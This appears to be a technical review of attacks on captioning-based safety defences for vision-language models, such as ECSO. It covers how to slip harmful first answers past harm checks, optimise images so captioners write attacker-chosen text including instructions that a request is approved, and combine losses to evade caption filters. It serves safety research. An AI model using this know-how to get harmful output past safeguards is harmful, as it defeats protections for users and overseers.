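# Attacks on safety pipelines that turn images into captions

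## How captioning defences work

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A captioning defence is a safety pipeline built around such a model. It turns the image into a written description so that safety behaviour learned on text can act on what the image shows. The captioner is the model that writes the description, or the step in which a model writes it. The downstream model then writes the final answer. In some designs, one model does both jobs.

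Captioning defences address a weakness in how vision-language models are usually built. Developers take a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests and connect it to a component that converts images into a form the language model can process. The refusals do not carry over reliably, and a model that refuses a harmful question in plain text will often answer it when a picture is added. Developers can retrain the model on harmful image-and-text examples, but someone has to collect those examples, and they may not cover the next attack. Captioning needs no retraining, but it gives attackers a new target because safety then depends partly on text derived from a picture the attacker may have supplied.

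### Why a picture weakens refusals

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how attaching an image affects a model's safety before proposing ECSO, a captioning defence named after the paper's title. They tested five models on VLSafe, a dataset of 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a benign image. Every question can be answered without the image, so they could compare each model's answers to the same questions with and without it. Without the image, all five models gave harmless answers nearly 100% of the time. With it, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B, mPLUG-Owl2-7B and InternLM-XComposer did so only about 20% of the time. Only Qwen-VL-Chat avoided this large drop. These were leading open models when the paper came out in 2024, and the figures apply to that generation. The test doesn't cover harmful images, because the malicious content in VLSafe is in the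 typed question.

Later the same year Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, ran the comparison with more conditions. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the VLSafe questions with the original picture attached. With a blank image instead, the figure was 56.87%. A written caption in place of the picture brought it down to 5.52%, and the question alone to 1.91%. A blank image has no content that could mislead a model, yet it did nearly as much damage as a photograph. (Gou and colleagues' result of about 20% harmless answers implies something near 80% unsafe for the same model and dataset. They used GPT-4 as the judge and checked its verdicts by hand, while Liu and colleagues used a small Llama model, which probably explains part of the gap.)

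Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. Developers train the vision and language parts separately, and inputs that include an image end up in a different region of that vector space from the plain text on which the model learned to refuse. Plots of the vectors showed two separate clusters. The researchers found stronger evidence by estimating the shift caused by an image and subtracting it while the model was running. This cut the unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15% without retraining the model or removing the image.

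None of this tested a captioning defence directly. The 5.52% figure comes close, since it shows that refusals mostly returned when a description replaced the picture.

It is less clear whether the same holds for current models. In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that Qwen3.5 models gave when shown an image with answers that a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, gave from the Qwen3.5 models' captions alone. Averaged over five safety benchmarks, the instruction-tuned 4B model scored 57.00 with the image, while the caption-only route scored 39.37. For the base version, without that tuning, the image scored 38.31 and the caption 42.80. These results weaken the assumption that text is always the safer route, but they cannot show that images have become harmless, because both the input and the answering model change. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded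 Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of recent commercial models have largely blocked the simplest image attacks, in which the attacker draws harmful text as a picture. With no defence added, harmful requests disguised as set-theory problems succeeded against gemini-2.5-flash-lite 54% of the time as text and 34% of the time as an image of that text.

### The four steps of ECSO

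Let $v$ be the image, $x$ the user's question, and $F_\theta$ the vision-language model with weights $\theta$. ECSO starts by letting the model answer as usual:

$$\tilde{y} = F_\theta(v, x)$$

The user does not see $\tilde{y}$ yet. ECSO puts the question and this first answer into a template, $P_{\text{det}}$, which asks whether the response is harmful, unsafe and unethical and allows only a yes or a no. The same model, with the image still in its input, returns the verdict $s$:

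$$s = F_\theta(v, P_{\text{det}}(x, \tilde{y}))$$

On a "no", the user receives $\tilde{y}$ and the process ends without a caption. Only on a "yes" does ECSO drop the first answer and ask the model to describe the image. The template for this request, $P_{\text{trans}}$, contains the user's question, which makes the result a query-aware caption $c$:

$$c = F_\theta(v, P_{\text{trans}}(x))$$

ECSO then removes the image and asks the question again, with the caption as text:

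$$y = F_\theta(\text{null}, P_{\text{gen}}(c, x))$$

Here "null" stands for the missing image. The template $P_{\text{gen}}$ presents the caption to the model as a hint about a question on an image and requests an answer that is "HARMLESS and ETHICAL". The user receives $y$.

How captioning helps depends on whether the harmful content is in the question or the image. If the typed question is malicious and the picture incidental, as in VLSafe, the language model can recognise the harm from the question's text, whether or not the caption mentions anything harmful. If the question is innocuous but refers to a harmful phrase written in the picture, the captioner has to copy that phrase into the caption so that the language model receives it as text and can refuse. Gou and colleagues report large gains in both situations, including 71.3 percentage points on VLSafe for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

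The harm check decides whether any captioning takes place. Gou and colleagues placed it after the first answer because harm is easier to spot in a response than in a request. LLaVA-1.5-7B sorted safe from unsafe cases with 95.0% accuracy when it judged the response, 82.6% when it judged the caption and question, and 75.6% when it judged the image and question. The test set was probably easy, since all 500 unsafe responses answered questions from safety benchmarks and all 500 safe ones answered prompts from LLaVA's ordinary training data. Across three standard benchmarks and five models, the check flagged only 0% to 4.59% of harmless queries. Zhang and colleagues count two model calls when the check returns "no" and four when it returns "yes". The order of the steps matters to an attacker because a harmful first answer that gets past the check goes to the user without any captioning.

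ECSO also uses a single model throughout. This keeps computing requirements low and avoids training, but the attacker's image goes into the first three of the four calls, including the harm check. In the last call, the language model still differs slightly from the one that originally learned to refuse, because its developers altered it when they connected it to the vision component. When Gou and colleagues used the original language model for the final answer, InternLM-XComposer's harmless rate on VLSafe rose from 81.6% to 89.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's rose from 91.8% to 93.3%. They left this change out of ECSO because it would require two language models in memory.

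The pipeline runs no further checks between the captioner and the final answer. It inserts the caption into the last prompt as ordinary text beside the user's question, without marking it as coming from an outside party, and the prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the caption. Any sentence an image can cause the captioner to write will therefore reach the downstream model as a hint.

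A query-aware captioner is given the user's question so that the caption will include the details the answer needs, but the captioner may start to answer the question. Gou and colleagues give an example from FigStep, a benchmark of harmful instructions rendered as images of text. The picture shows an instruction above a numbered list with blank entries, and Qwen-VL-Chat's caption filled them in. ECSO still refused in the final step.

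### Replacing the image or screening it

ECSO is an image-replacing pipeline. When it captions an image, the model that answers receives the caption instead of the image. In a caption-screening pipeline, a text filter uses the caption only to decide whether to allow or block the request. If the request is allowed, the downstream model still receives the image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) judged pictures by their captions when they evaluated *Moderator*, a system that edits the weights of a text-to-image model so that it stops producing forbidden content. They had BLIP, a captioning model, describe each picture, and then asked the language model Vicuna-7B to rate the description's harm from 0 to 10. Vicuna never received the picture; they instructed it to treat the harm of the caption as an indication of the harm of the image. Average ratings were above 7 for the original models and below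 4 after editing. The task was easier than live filtering because nobody had designed the pictures to mislead BLIP, and the prompt specified which type of harm Vicuna should expect. The evaluation therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test how it stands up to attack.

The two designs treat a harmless request differently. Suppose a user sends a photograph of two elephants and asks where they are standing, a case adapted from one of Gou and colleagues' examples. Under ECSO, the model looks at the photograph and answers, the harm check finds no harm, and the user gets that answer without any captioning. If the check raises a false alarm, the model writes a caption with the question in its prompt. The caption gives the elephants' positions, so the text-only step can still answer correctly. When Gou and colleagues removed the question from the captioning prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a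 caption with no useful clue to the positions, and the final answer was wrong.

A caption-screening pipeline would first send the same photograph to the captioner. If the caption read "two elephants in a field", the filter would find nothing harmful in it, and the downstream model would answer the question from the photograph itself. The user would never notice if the caption miscounted the elephants or omitted their positions. A bad caption doesn't make this design less accurate, but it can make it much less safe, because the filter checks only the caption while the downstream model responds to anything in the photograph.

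Gou and colleagues also tested a version of ECSO that kept the image beside the caption in the last step. LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate on VLSafe fell from 91.8% with standard ECSO to 85.6% with this version. It fell further on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts most of the harmful content in the pictures. They conclude that removing the image is the key to safer answers, which seems too strong for VLSafe. The undefended model gave harmless answers there about 20% of the time, so most of the improvement remained with the image present and must have come from the harm check, the caption, and the instruction to answer harmlessly. They report that the instruction by itself helps but does not solve the problem. This variant is not a caption-screening pipeline either, since no filter reads the caption.

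Some methods fit neither design. Ma and colleagues train a model to write a caption and then its answer in a single response. The image stays in the model's input throughout instead of being replaced by the caption, and no separate filter can stop the request.

### Kinds of attack and how researchers score them

An attacker can craft an image that makes the captioner write something harmless-looking, or a target caption, which is text the attacker chooses. The attacker can also send harmful content without manipulating the captioner, relying on an accurate caption to pass it to a downstream model that will act on it. If the downstream model or a human reader sees something that the caption does not convey, the attacker can hide the harm there.

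Which attacks are feasible depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The gradients show how a small change to each pixel would change the output, so the attacker can adjust an image step by step until the model produces the wanted text. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and typically sends inputs and reads the outputs. One way around this limit is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises an image on models they hold and then uses it on a model they cannot inspect. White-box attacks are possible when ECSO is used with a downloadable model such as LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues used ECSO with commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to which they had only black-box access.

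An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. An attacker who knows ECSO's steps might look for an image whose caption misleads the final step, or a question that makes the first answer look harmless to the harm check. A benchmark that predates a defence cannot include such attacks, so a good score on it is weaker evidence that the defence works.

Many image attacks start from an ordinary picture and alter it slightly. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change to any pixel that the attacker is allowed. If $v$ is the original and $v'$ the altered image, the constraint is

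$$\max_i |v'_i - v_i| \le \epsilon$$

where $i$ runs over all the colour values of all the pixels. These values usually range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of them by at most 8 steps, which people often fail to notice. The budget has no role in attacks that build a new picture from scratch, such as an image of written text.

Two measures of outcome recur in this literature. The harmless rate is the share of responses judged harmless. For a set of responses $D$,

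$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} I(d)$$

where $I(d)$ is 1 if the judge finds response $d$ harmless and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as scored by a stated judge. When the goal is a harmful answer and the same judge scores the same responses, the two rates add up to 100%. When the goal is a particular caption, they have no fixed relation, since a captioner can write exactly what the attacker wanted and the downstream model can still refuse.

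Both measures depend on which responses the judge classifies as harmful. Zhang and colleagues had three more language models re-score their stored responses to see how much this mattered. For attacks that hide a request inside a code-completion task, the measured success rates differed by a factor of two to four on identical responses, mostly because some judges classified half-finished code as harmful and others did not. The paper's main effect had the same direction under every judge, but Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between papers that use different judges.

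## What an attack on the pipeline has to achieve

An attack succeeds when harmful text reaches the user. An attacker who fully controls a caption may still get a refusal, while ECSO can return a harmful answer before the model has written any caption. The order of the steps in each pipeline determines how harmful text can reach the user.

### Two routes through ECSO

ECSO gives the user either the model's first answer or a replacement that the model writes from the caption. A harmful first answer reaches the user if the harm check misses it. If the check catches it, the attack can still succeed, provided the replacement is harmful too. Let $h$ be the share of attempts in which the first answer is harmful, $m$ the share of those harmful answers that the check misses, and $r$ the share of caught answers whose replacement is still harmful. The attack success rate is then

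$$S = h\,m + h\,(1-m)\,r$$

The formula leaves out a minor case, where the check wrongly flags a harmless first answer and the replacement is harmful. The following numbers are invented to show how the two terms behave.

| $h$ | $m$ | $r$ | Missed by the check | Harmful replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.5% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 35.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
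| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.5% | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 52.5% |

Raising $m$ from 0.05 to 0.50 almost quadruples the success rate, and the attacker doesn't need to influence the captioner, only to get a harmful answer that looks innocuous to the check. Raising $r$ to 0.50 instead increases the success rate by about as much. Raising both adds less than the sum of the separate gains, because an answer that passes the check is never replaced. Under this formula, the success rate cannot exceed $h$, the rate with no defence.

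Published results put limits on $m$ and $r$ for one benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, Gou and colleagues report a harmless rate of 91.8% with ECSO, a gain of 71.3 points. So about 79.5% of answers were harmful without the defence and 8.2% with it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 0.10 for $m + (1-m)r$, so neither $m$ nor $r$ can have been much above 10%. The harm check's accuracy is consistent with this but doesn't determine $m$. It was 95.0% on 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses, which means 50 errors, and $m$ would be 10% if all 50 were misses. These are averages over questions that nobody wrote with ECSO in mind, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for images and questions on which $m$ or $r$ is far higher.

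The order of the steps also makes it harder to attack only the captioner. Even if an image would produce exactly the caption the attacker wants, the model writes that caption only if the check flags its first answer. If the first answer is harmless, the check returns "no" and the user gets that answer. An image-replacing pipeline that captions every image is simpler to attack in this respect, because the attack's success rate is just the share of text-only answers that are harmful.

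The harm check is a more direct target, because the image is still in the model's input when it gives its verdict. With white-box access, an attacker could optimise the image to make "no" more likely. Gou and colleagues found that the check was about as accurate without the image as with it, which suggests that a defender could remove the image at this step with little loss of accuracy. The attacker could then influence the verdict only through the wording of the question and the first answer. Their test used ordinary benchmark images, so it doesn't measure how much an image optimised against the check could influence the verdict.

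### What a misleading caption costs the attacker

Gou and colleagues point out that once an image-replacing pipeline reaches the captioning step, harmful content in the image either becomes text or drops out of the process. Neither outcome is much use to an attacker who put the request in the picture. Suppose the attacker sends an image that names a crime, with a typed question asking how to do what the picture shows. If the caption names the crime, the downstream model receives it as text, the form in which it learned to refuse such requests. If the attacker has altered the image so that the caption reads "a cup of coffee on a table", the downstream model explains how to make coffee, because the request could reach it only through the caption.

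Misdirection can still help when the request is in the typed question. The caption then only has to supply a false setting, such as a classroom or a film set, that makes the request look legitimate. This is difficult because the setting has to overcome the refusal that a harmful question in plain text would normally trigger.

The caption can also carry instructions. Since ECSO tells the downstream model to rely on the caption, an attacker could aim for a caption that says the request is approved or that the model should not refuse. Zhang and colleagues tried such an image against ECSO. Instructions matter even more when the attacker is not the user. A seller who alters a product photograph cannot type into a shopper's assistant, so the caption may be the seller's only way to give it text.

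Getting the instruction into the caption is only part of what an attack has to achieve. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on web agents that read captions as an aid. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of captions, but only 31% of the attacks reached their goal. Those agents used captions to improve performance, not for safety, so the figures do not transfer to ECSO. They do show why the success rate for captions is a poor measure of how often an attack succeeds against the whole pipeline.

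The conflict disappears if the downstream model will answer the harmful request even when an accurate caption states it plainly. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO depends heavily on the language model's ability to recognise unsafe requests. The conflict also does not apply to ECSO's first answer, which the model writes with the image as input. An attacker with a harmful request in a picture therefore has good reason to prefer getting this first answer past the harm check.

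### One image that has to pass and to work

A caption-screening pipeline removes this conflict because the downstream model receives the image regardless of what the caption omits. The attacker needs a single image that gets a harmful answer from the downstream model and whose caption passes the text filter.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker makes 100 images. In separate tests, 90 have captions that pass the filter and 60 draw harmful answers. The filter blocks only 10 images, so even if all 10 are among the 60 harmful ones, 50 attacks succeed. If all 10 are among the others, 60 succeed. The joint success rate therefore lies between 50% and 60%. In general, for a pass rate $a$ and a harmful-answer rate $b$,

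$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

Multiplying the rates gives 54%, but that is right only if passing the filter is unrelated to whether the image works, and in practice the two are often related. If the written words or objects that provoke a harmful answer also tend to appear in captions, the filter will block the most effective images and the combined rate will fall towards the lower limit. For weaker attacks the range is too wide to be useful. Rates of 60% and 40%, for example, are consistent with a combined rate anywhere from 0% to 40%. Researchers have to score both outcomes on the same images, because separate tests of the captioner and the downstream model don't measure how often both fail on the same image.

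### Why gradients stop at the caption

In a single model, an unbroken chain of operations connects the pixels to the output probabilities, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients from end to end.

A captioning step breaks the gradient connection between the image and the final answer. At each position in the caption, the captioner computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, then picks one. If the captioner always picks the most probable token, a tiny change to the image shifts the probabilities but usually doesn't change the pick, so the caption and the final answer stay the same. A slightly larger change may make the caption jump from "dog" to "cat". The gradient of the final answer with respect to the pixels is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image.

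ECSO generates its replacement answer from a caption instead of the image. In a caption-screening pipeline, the filter checks a caption instead of the image, but the downstream model still uses the image to answer.

The break is more an inconvenience than a barrier, because the attacker can split the problem in two there. In the first half, which involves only text, the attacker writes candidate captions, puts each into the final prompt with the user's question, and keeps one that leads the downstream model to the desired answer. If the pipeline screens captions instead, any caption that passes the filter will do. The chosen text becomes the target caption, and in the second half the attacker optimises an image until the captioner produces it.

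### The target-caption loss

Researchers worked on the second half of the problem years before captioning defences appeared. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used the fact that a captioner assigns a probability to any sentence, even one it would never normally write about the image. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so an attacker who wants to make a target caption likely must make each of its tokens likely in turn.

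Write the target caption as tokens $c^*_1, \dots, c^*_T$, the original image as $v$, and the attacker's change to it as $\delta$. For a captioner that receives ECSO's captioning prompt $P_{\text{trans}}(x)$, which contains the user's question $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cap}}(\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(c^*_t \,\middle|\, c^*_1, \dots, c^*_{t-1},\; v+\delta,\; P_{\text{trans}}(x)\right)$$

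with $\delta$ kept within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

A lower loss means a more probable target caption. If the three tokens of a target caption have probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the caption has a probability of 0.432 and the loss is about 0.84. Every term in the loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels, because the target tokens are fixed and the calculation doesn't involve selecting tokens. The attacker can therefore use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and, after each step, resets any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value.

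Published attacks differ in the details. Chen and colleagues' formula has no captioning prompt, and it penalises the total squared change to the image instead of setting a hard limit as the version above does. Wu and colleagues used the same likelihood with a hard limit of 16/256 per pixel value. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes an attack on the BLIP captioner that minimises the loss over a batch of images, applying the same change to the same patches of every image. The aim is a single perturbation that works on images the attacker has not seen.

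The text that best manipulates the downstream model may be hard to get out of the captioner, and the attacker may have to settle for a weaker caption. Chen and colleagues drew their target captions from sentences the same captioner had written for other photographs, so they already knew it could produce them, but an order to ignore safety rules is much less natural for a captioner to write.

### When the target caption fails to appear

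The loss scores each token as if the captioner had already written all the earlier target tokens. This technique, called teacher forcing, is borrowed from training. In use, the captioner continues from the tokens it has actually written. If the target starts with "A" but the captioner starts with "The", the attacker has optimised every later token to follow an opening that the captioner did not write.

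The assumption is harmless when the captioner always picks the most probable token and each target token ranks first. The captioner then writes the first target token, which makes the condition for the second one true, and so on to the end. A low total loss does not guarantee this, because a long caption can have a good average and one token in second place. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a loss that acts on the ranking directly. With $z_t^{(k)}$ as the captioner's raw score for token $k$ at position $t$, it is

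$$\sum_t \max\left\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq c^*_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(c^*_t)}\right\}$$

Once a target token leads its nearest rival by the margin $\kappa$, its term stops changing and the optimiser works on the tokens that haven't reached that margin. The attack was also tried with only a few required keywords, which could appear anywhere in the caption. This version had no complete target sentence to feed in, so it periodically ran the captioner on the altered image and used the latest caption as the earlier tokens. An attacker who only needs the caption to contain one misleading word could use this version.

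Random sampling makes exact control harder. Many models pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they don't always pick the top-ranked token. In the three-token example, a captioner that always picks the top token writes the target every time, while one that samples writes it 43% of the time. Longer captions are harder to reproduce exactly. If each of 20 tokens has a 95% probability, the exact caption appears in only about 36% of attempts. *MAA* (2025), a study of attacks on vision-language models, notes that large models give different responses to the same image at different times. However, an attacker who can submit the image repeatedly may need only one success, and a paraphrase of the target may work just as well.

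ECSO writes a query-aware caption, so each new question changes the captioning prompt and, with it, the probabilities in the attacker's loss. This is a problem mainly for an attacker who is not the user. A malicious user knows the question in advance, but someone who plants an image on a web page does not, and would have to optimise over a collection of likely questions, much as *CaptionFool* does over a collection of images. A fixed prompt such as "describe this image" would make that unnecessary. Query-awareness may therefore give some protection against planted images, although Gou and colleagues introduced it to keep answers useful and did not test it as a security measure.

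If the captioner is unknown, the attacker cannot compute the loss and has to rely on a transfer attack. *MAA* reports weak results on two large models, MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, and attributes them to differences in architecture and training between those models and the ones used to craft the images. Wu and colleagues, who had no access to the captioner's weights, instead used several versions of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared vector space. They moved the image closer to the attacker's text and away from a text describing what they wanted to suppress. This steers the image towards a meaning but does not determine the caption's wording.

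### Optimising for both models at once

Against a caption-screening pipeline, the attacker can add a second loss for the downstream model. Let $a^*$ be the start of an answer the attacker wants, and let $q$ be the downstream model's token probabilities:

$$L_{\text{down}}(\delta) = -\sum_{t} \log q\left(a^*_t \,\middle|\, a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{t-1},\; v+\delta,\; x\right)$$

The attacker then minimises a weighted sum under the same perturbation budget:

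$$L_{\text{joint}}(\delta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{down}}(\delta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{cap}}(\delta)$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the harmless-looking caption and less to the harmful answer. Both terms have gradients, because the target caption is fixed text and the downstream model receives the image. In an image-replacing pipeline, the replacement answer depends on the image only through the caption, so $L_{\text{down}}$ would have no gradient and the attacker has to go back to choosing the caption first.

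Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *GuardT2I*, a defence for text-to-image models. They trained a language model to turn the image generator's internal representation of a prompt back into plain text, which exposes requests disguised as nonsense. The system rejects a prompt if the recovered text contains forbidden words or differs too much from what the user typed. The researchers attacked it themselves with full knowledge of the defence, using a weighted sum of a loss for the generator and a loss for the guard. They tried 100 prompts at each of several weights. As the guard's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of prompts that got past it rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that produced forbidden images fell from 36% to 12.67%. The share of all prompts that both got past the guard and produced forbidden images peaked at 16%, with equal weights.

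Yang and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, because a prompt must keep its harmful meaning to work, and that meaning makes it detectable. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on another text-to-image defence, gives the same explanation for why adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.84% of the time. The conflict is probably weaker for captioning defences. GuardT2I reads the same representation that steers the image generator and can compare its output with the typed prompt. A caption filter has no original text to compare with, and the captioner may process the image quite differently from the downstream model, so an image can more easily affect one and not the other.

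A low joint success rate can also mean that the attack was poor. When Yang and colleagues doubled the number of optimisation steps, their best result rose to 24%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) had argued in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that weighted sums are a bad way to fool two components at once. They attacked image classifiers protected by detectors that look for tampered inputs. In what they call perturbation waste, an optimiser can use up the perturbation budget pushing the detector's score far below the alarm threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. The right weight is also unknown in advance and may change during optimisation.

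Bryniarski and colleagues proposed working on one condition at a time and switching when that condition holds. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step can undo the last, so they also tried removing from each step the part that would disturb the other component. If $g_1$ is the gradient for the component under attack and $g_2$ the gradient for the other, the step uses

$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

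Against one detector, this method raised the attack success rate from the 2% reported by the detector's designers to 100%, under the same limit on changes to the image. The method also broke three other detectors. These experiments don't show that it would work as well on a captioning pipeline, because a classifier's label is a much simpler output than a caption or an answer. They are still a good reason to distrust a claim of robustness that rests on a single weighted-sum attack.

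### Searching without gradients

Score-based search does not require access to the model's gradients. The attacker submits an image, scores the returned text for closeness to the goal, changes the image slightly and tries again. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes a version that scores the similarity between the model's response and a target text. The attacker estimates the gradient by making many small random changes to the image and measuring how each one affects the score. According to the same paper, an attacker can combine this search with a transfer attack.

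The search needs only inputs and outputs, so the attacker can run it on a whole pipeline, including the discrete caption, without first choosing a target caption. It takes many queries, and the score has to vary enough to guide the search. ECSO returns only the final text, so the attacker sees neither the caption nor the result of the harm check. If slightly different images all lead to the same refusal, they all get the same score, and the attacker can't tell which changes help.

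## Experiments that control what a captioner says

Since 2017, researchers have been optimising images to change the captions that captioners produce. In all the experiments below, they attacked the captioner alone, with no filter to check the caption and no downstream model to act on it. The results are therefore direct evidence about only the captioning step of a defence, and their implications for the other steps have to be inferred.

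### Word-for-word control of an early captioner

Chen and colleagues tested their 2017 attack, Show-and-Fool, on Show-and-Tell, a captioner made of two networks. An image network, Inception-v3, turns the photograph into a set of features, and a recurrent network writes a caption from them word by word. They took 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and gave each one a target caption that the model had written for a different photograph. An attack counted as a success only if the new caption matched the target exactly. With full white-box access, 95.8% of the attacks succeeded. Each run of 1,000 optimisation steps took about 38 seconds on a single graphics card.

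The changes were very small, with an average Euclidean distance of 2.213 on pixel values running from −1 to 1. If the images were 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for Inception-v3, that is a typical change of about half a step on the 0–255 scale, although some pixels will have changed by more. Even the 4.2% of attacks that failed usually produced captions that shared many words with the target.

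In the keyword version, the success rates for one, two and three required words were 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0%. The captioner described one altered photograph of a cake as a dog and a cat playing with a frisbee. When several words were required, two of them could score highly for the same position in the sentence, such as "dog" and "cat" after an opening "A", though only one could appear there. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that once one keyword occupied a position, the others had to appear elsewhere.

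A caption is a harder target than a class label because a captioner can write an almost unlimited number of sentences, while a classifier chooses from a fixed list. Several captions may also describe the same picture correctly. If each sentence counted as a class, there could be more classes than training images, each a very small target.

Chen and colleagues tested whether attacking Inception-v3 alone would also control the caption. They used two standard methods to change the label it gave to 800 photographs, and both worked every time. They then ran Show-and-Tell on the altered photographs and accepted any caption even loosely related to the new label. If the label was broccoli, a caption that mentioned vegetables or food was enough. Even so, only 34.5% of the captions passed for one method and 22.4% for the other. The recurrent network works from features that Inception-v3 computes before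 it assigns a label, so an attack can change the label without changing those features in the way needed to produce a matching caption.

### Attacking only the visual encoder

In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) targeted those features directly. They trained a separate generator network to alter a source image so that the encoder, the part of the captioner that processes the image, produced similar features for it and for a chosen target photograph. The captioner's language model then wrote roughly what it would have written for the target photograph. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but no information about the language model.

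Aafaq and colleagues tested Show-and-Tell and a related model, Show-Attend-and-Tell, which goes back to the image features at every word. The share of captions identical to the target photograph's caption depended heavily on the perturbation budget. At the smallest budget, about 6/255, it was 31.9% for Show-and-Tell and 39.3% for Show-Attend-and-Tell. At the largest, about 38/255, it was 64.1% and 66.7%. (These figures follow the paper's tables, because its text assigns some of them to the wrong model.) The researchers suggest that Show-Attend-and-Tell did worse under attack because it relies on the image features throughout the sentence.

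They also scored captions with METEOR, a measure of word overlap that accepts synonyms. With a threshold of 0.15, the success rates at the largest budget rose to 90.1% and 95.3%. This standard is loose enough that, in one of their examples, a caption about a dog lying on the ground passed when the target was a black and white dog sitting next to a bottle.

Exact control was clearly harder without access to the language model, though the comparison with Show-and-Fool's 95.8% is rough because the two papers chose targets differently and set different limits on changes to the image. The access that Aafaq and colleagues assumed is realistic today because many vision-language models, including LLaVA, use a publicly available version of CLIP as their encoder. An attacker may therefore have the encoder's weights even when the rest of the system is private.

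### One set of patches for every photograph

Show-and-Fool needs a new optimisation for every image. *CaptionFool*, published in March 2026, instead applies one perturbation to every photograph. It attacks BLIP, a captioner that uses transformers rather than the older recurrent design and divides each image into small square patches.

The attack first measures which patches receive the most attention inside BLIP across a small batch of photographs, and keeps those that come up most often. It then adjusts the pixels in those patches over 150 steps, using the target-caption loss and a smaller term that increases the model's attention to them. The optimisation used 20 photographs from Flickr, and the final test used 50 separate photographs from MS-COCO.

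The paper's main result is an average success rate of 94% for ordinary words such as "pillow" and "cake", 96% for insults, and 95% for slang slurs after changing 7 of 577 patches, or about 1.2% of the image. BLIP divides a 384-by-384 image into 576 patches, so the 577th position probably belongs to an extra token that summarises the image. The individual results for insults average 93.5%, so the printed 96% is slightly too high. The discrepancy is larger when the attack changes only three patches. The printed averages are then 61% for insults and 46% for slang, while the individual results average 45% and 34%. The attack seems to need at least five patches to be reliable.

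The paper's claim of control over arbitrary captions goes further than its experiments. Every target was "a picture of a" followed by a word or short term, and the paper gives no rule for deciding whether a caption counts as a success. One of its example captions, for the target word "bottle", is "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". Since this differs from the target sentence, a success probably means only that the chosen word appeared. If so, the results are comparable to those of Show-and-Fool's keyword attack rather than its exact-caption attack.

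The motorcycle caption looks like an ordinary description with a bottle added. If the attack usually adds a word and leaves the rest of the description in place, it would not help an attacker get a harmful scene past a text filter, because the harmful words would still be in the caption.

The evidence on slang is also thin. The slurs came from an online database that includes some terms people use to get around word filters, and BLIP did write them. But nobody ran a moderation filter on the captions, so the claim that the slurs evade filters rests on their reputation. A keyword list that lacks the terms would miss them, but a classifier trained on hate speech might catch them. The ordinary words are more relevant to an attack on a captioning defence, because an attacker facing a filter wants the caption to look harmless.

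The changed patches are probably visible. The method that *CaptionFool* adapts puts no limit on how far each pixel inside a patch can change, and the paper describes the result as a noisy patch, though it also presents the small number of patches as a way to keep the change imperceptible. The seven patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, could look like the result of a damaged sensor or a poor print. *CaptionFool* includes no test with human viewers. A second version of the attack spreads the change more thinly but needs to alter 20% to 35% of all pixels. Visible noise would not matter to a user who uploads the image to an automated system, but it could lead people to notice an image planted on a web page.

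The tests all used white-box access to a single captioner, BLIP, which dates from 2022. *CaptionFool* does not establish whether the same patches would work on newer models.

### Transfer attacks on closed models

An attacker develops a transfer attack on models they hold, called surrogates. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three public CLIP encoders as surrogates for their M-Attack. They state that forcing an exact description out of a closed model is intractable. Instead of a target caption, they used a target photograph of what they wanted the model to describe.

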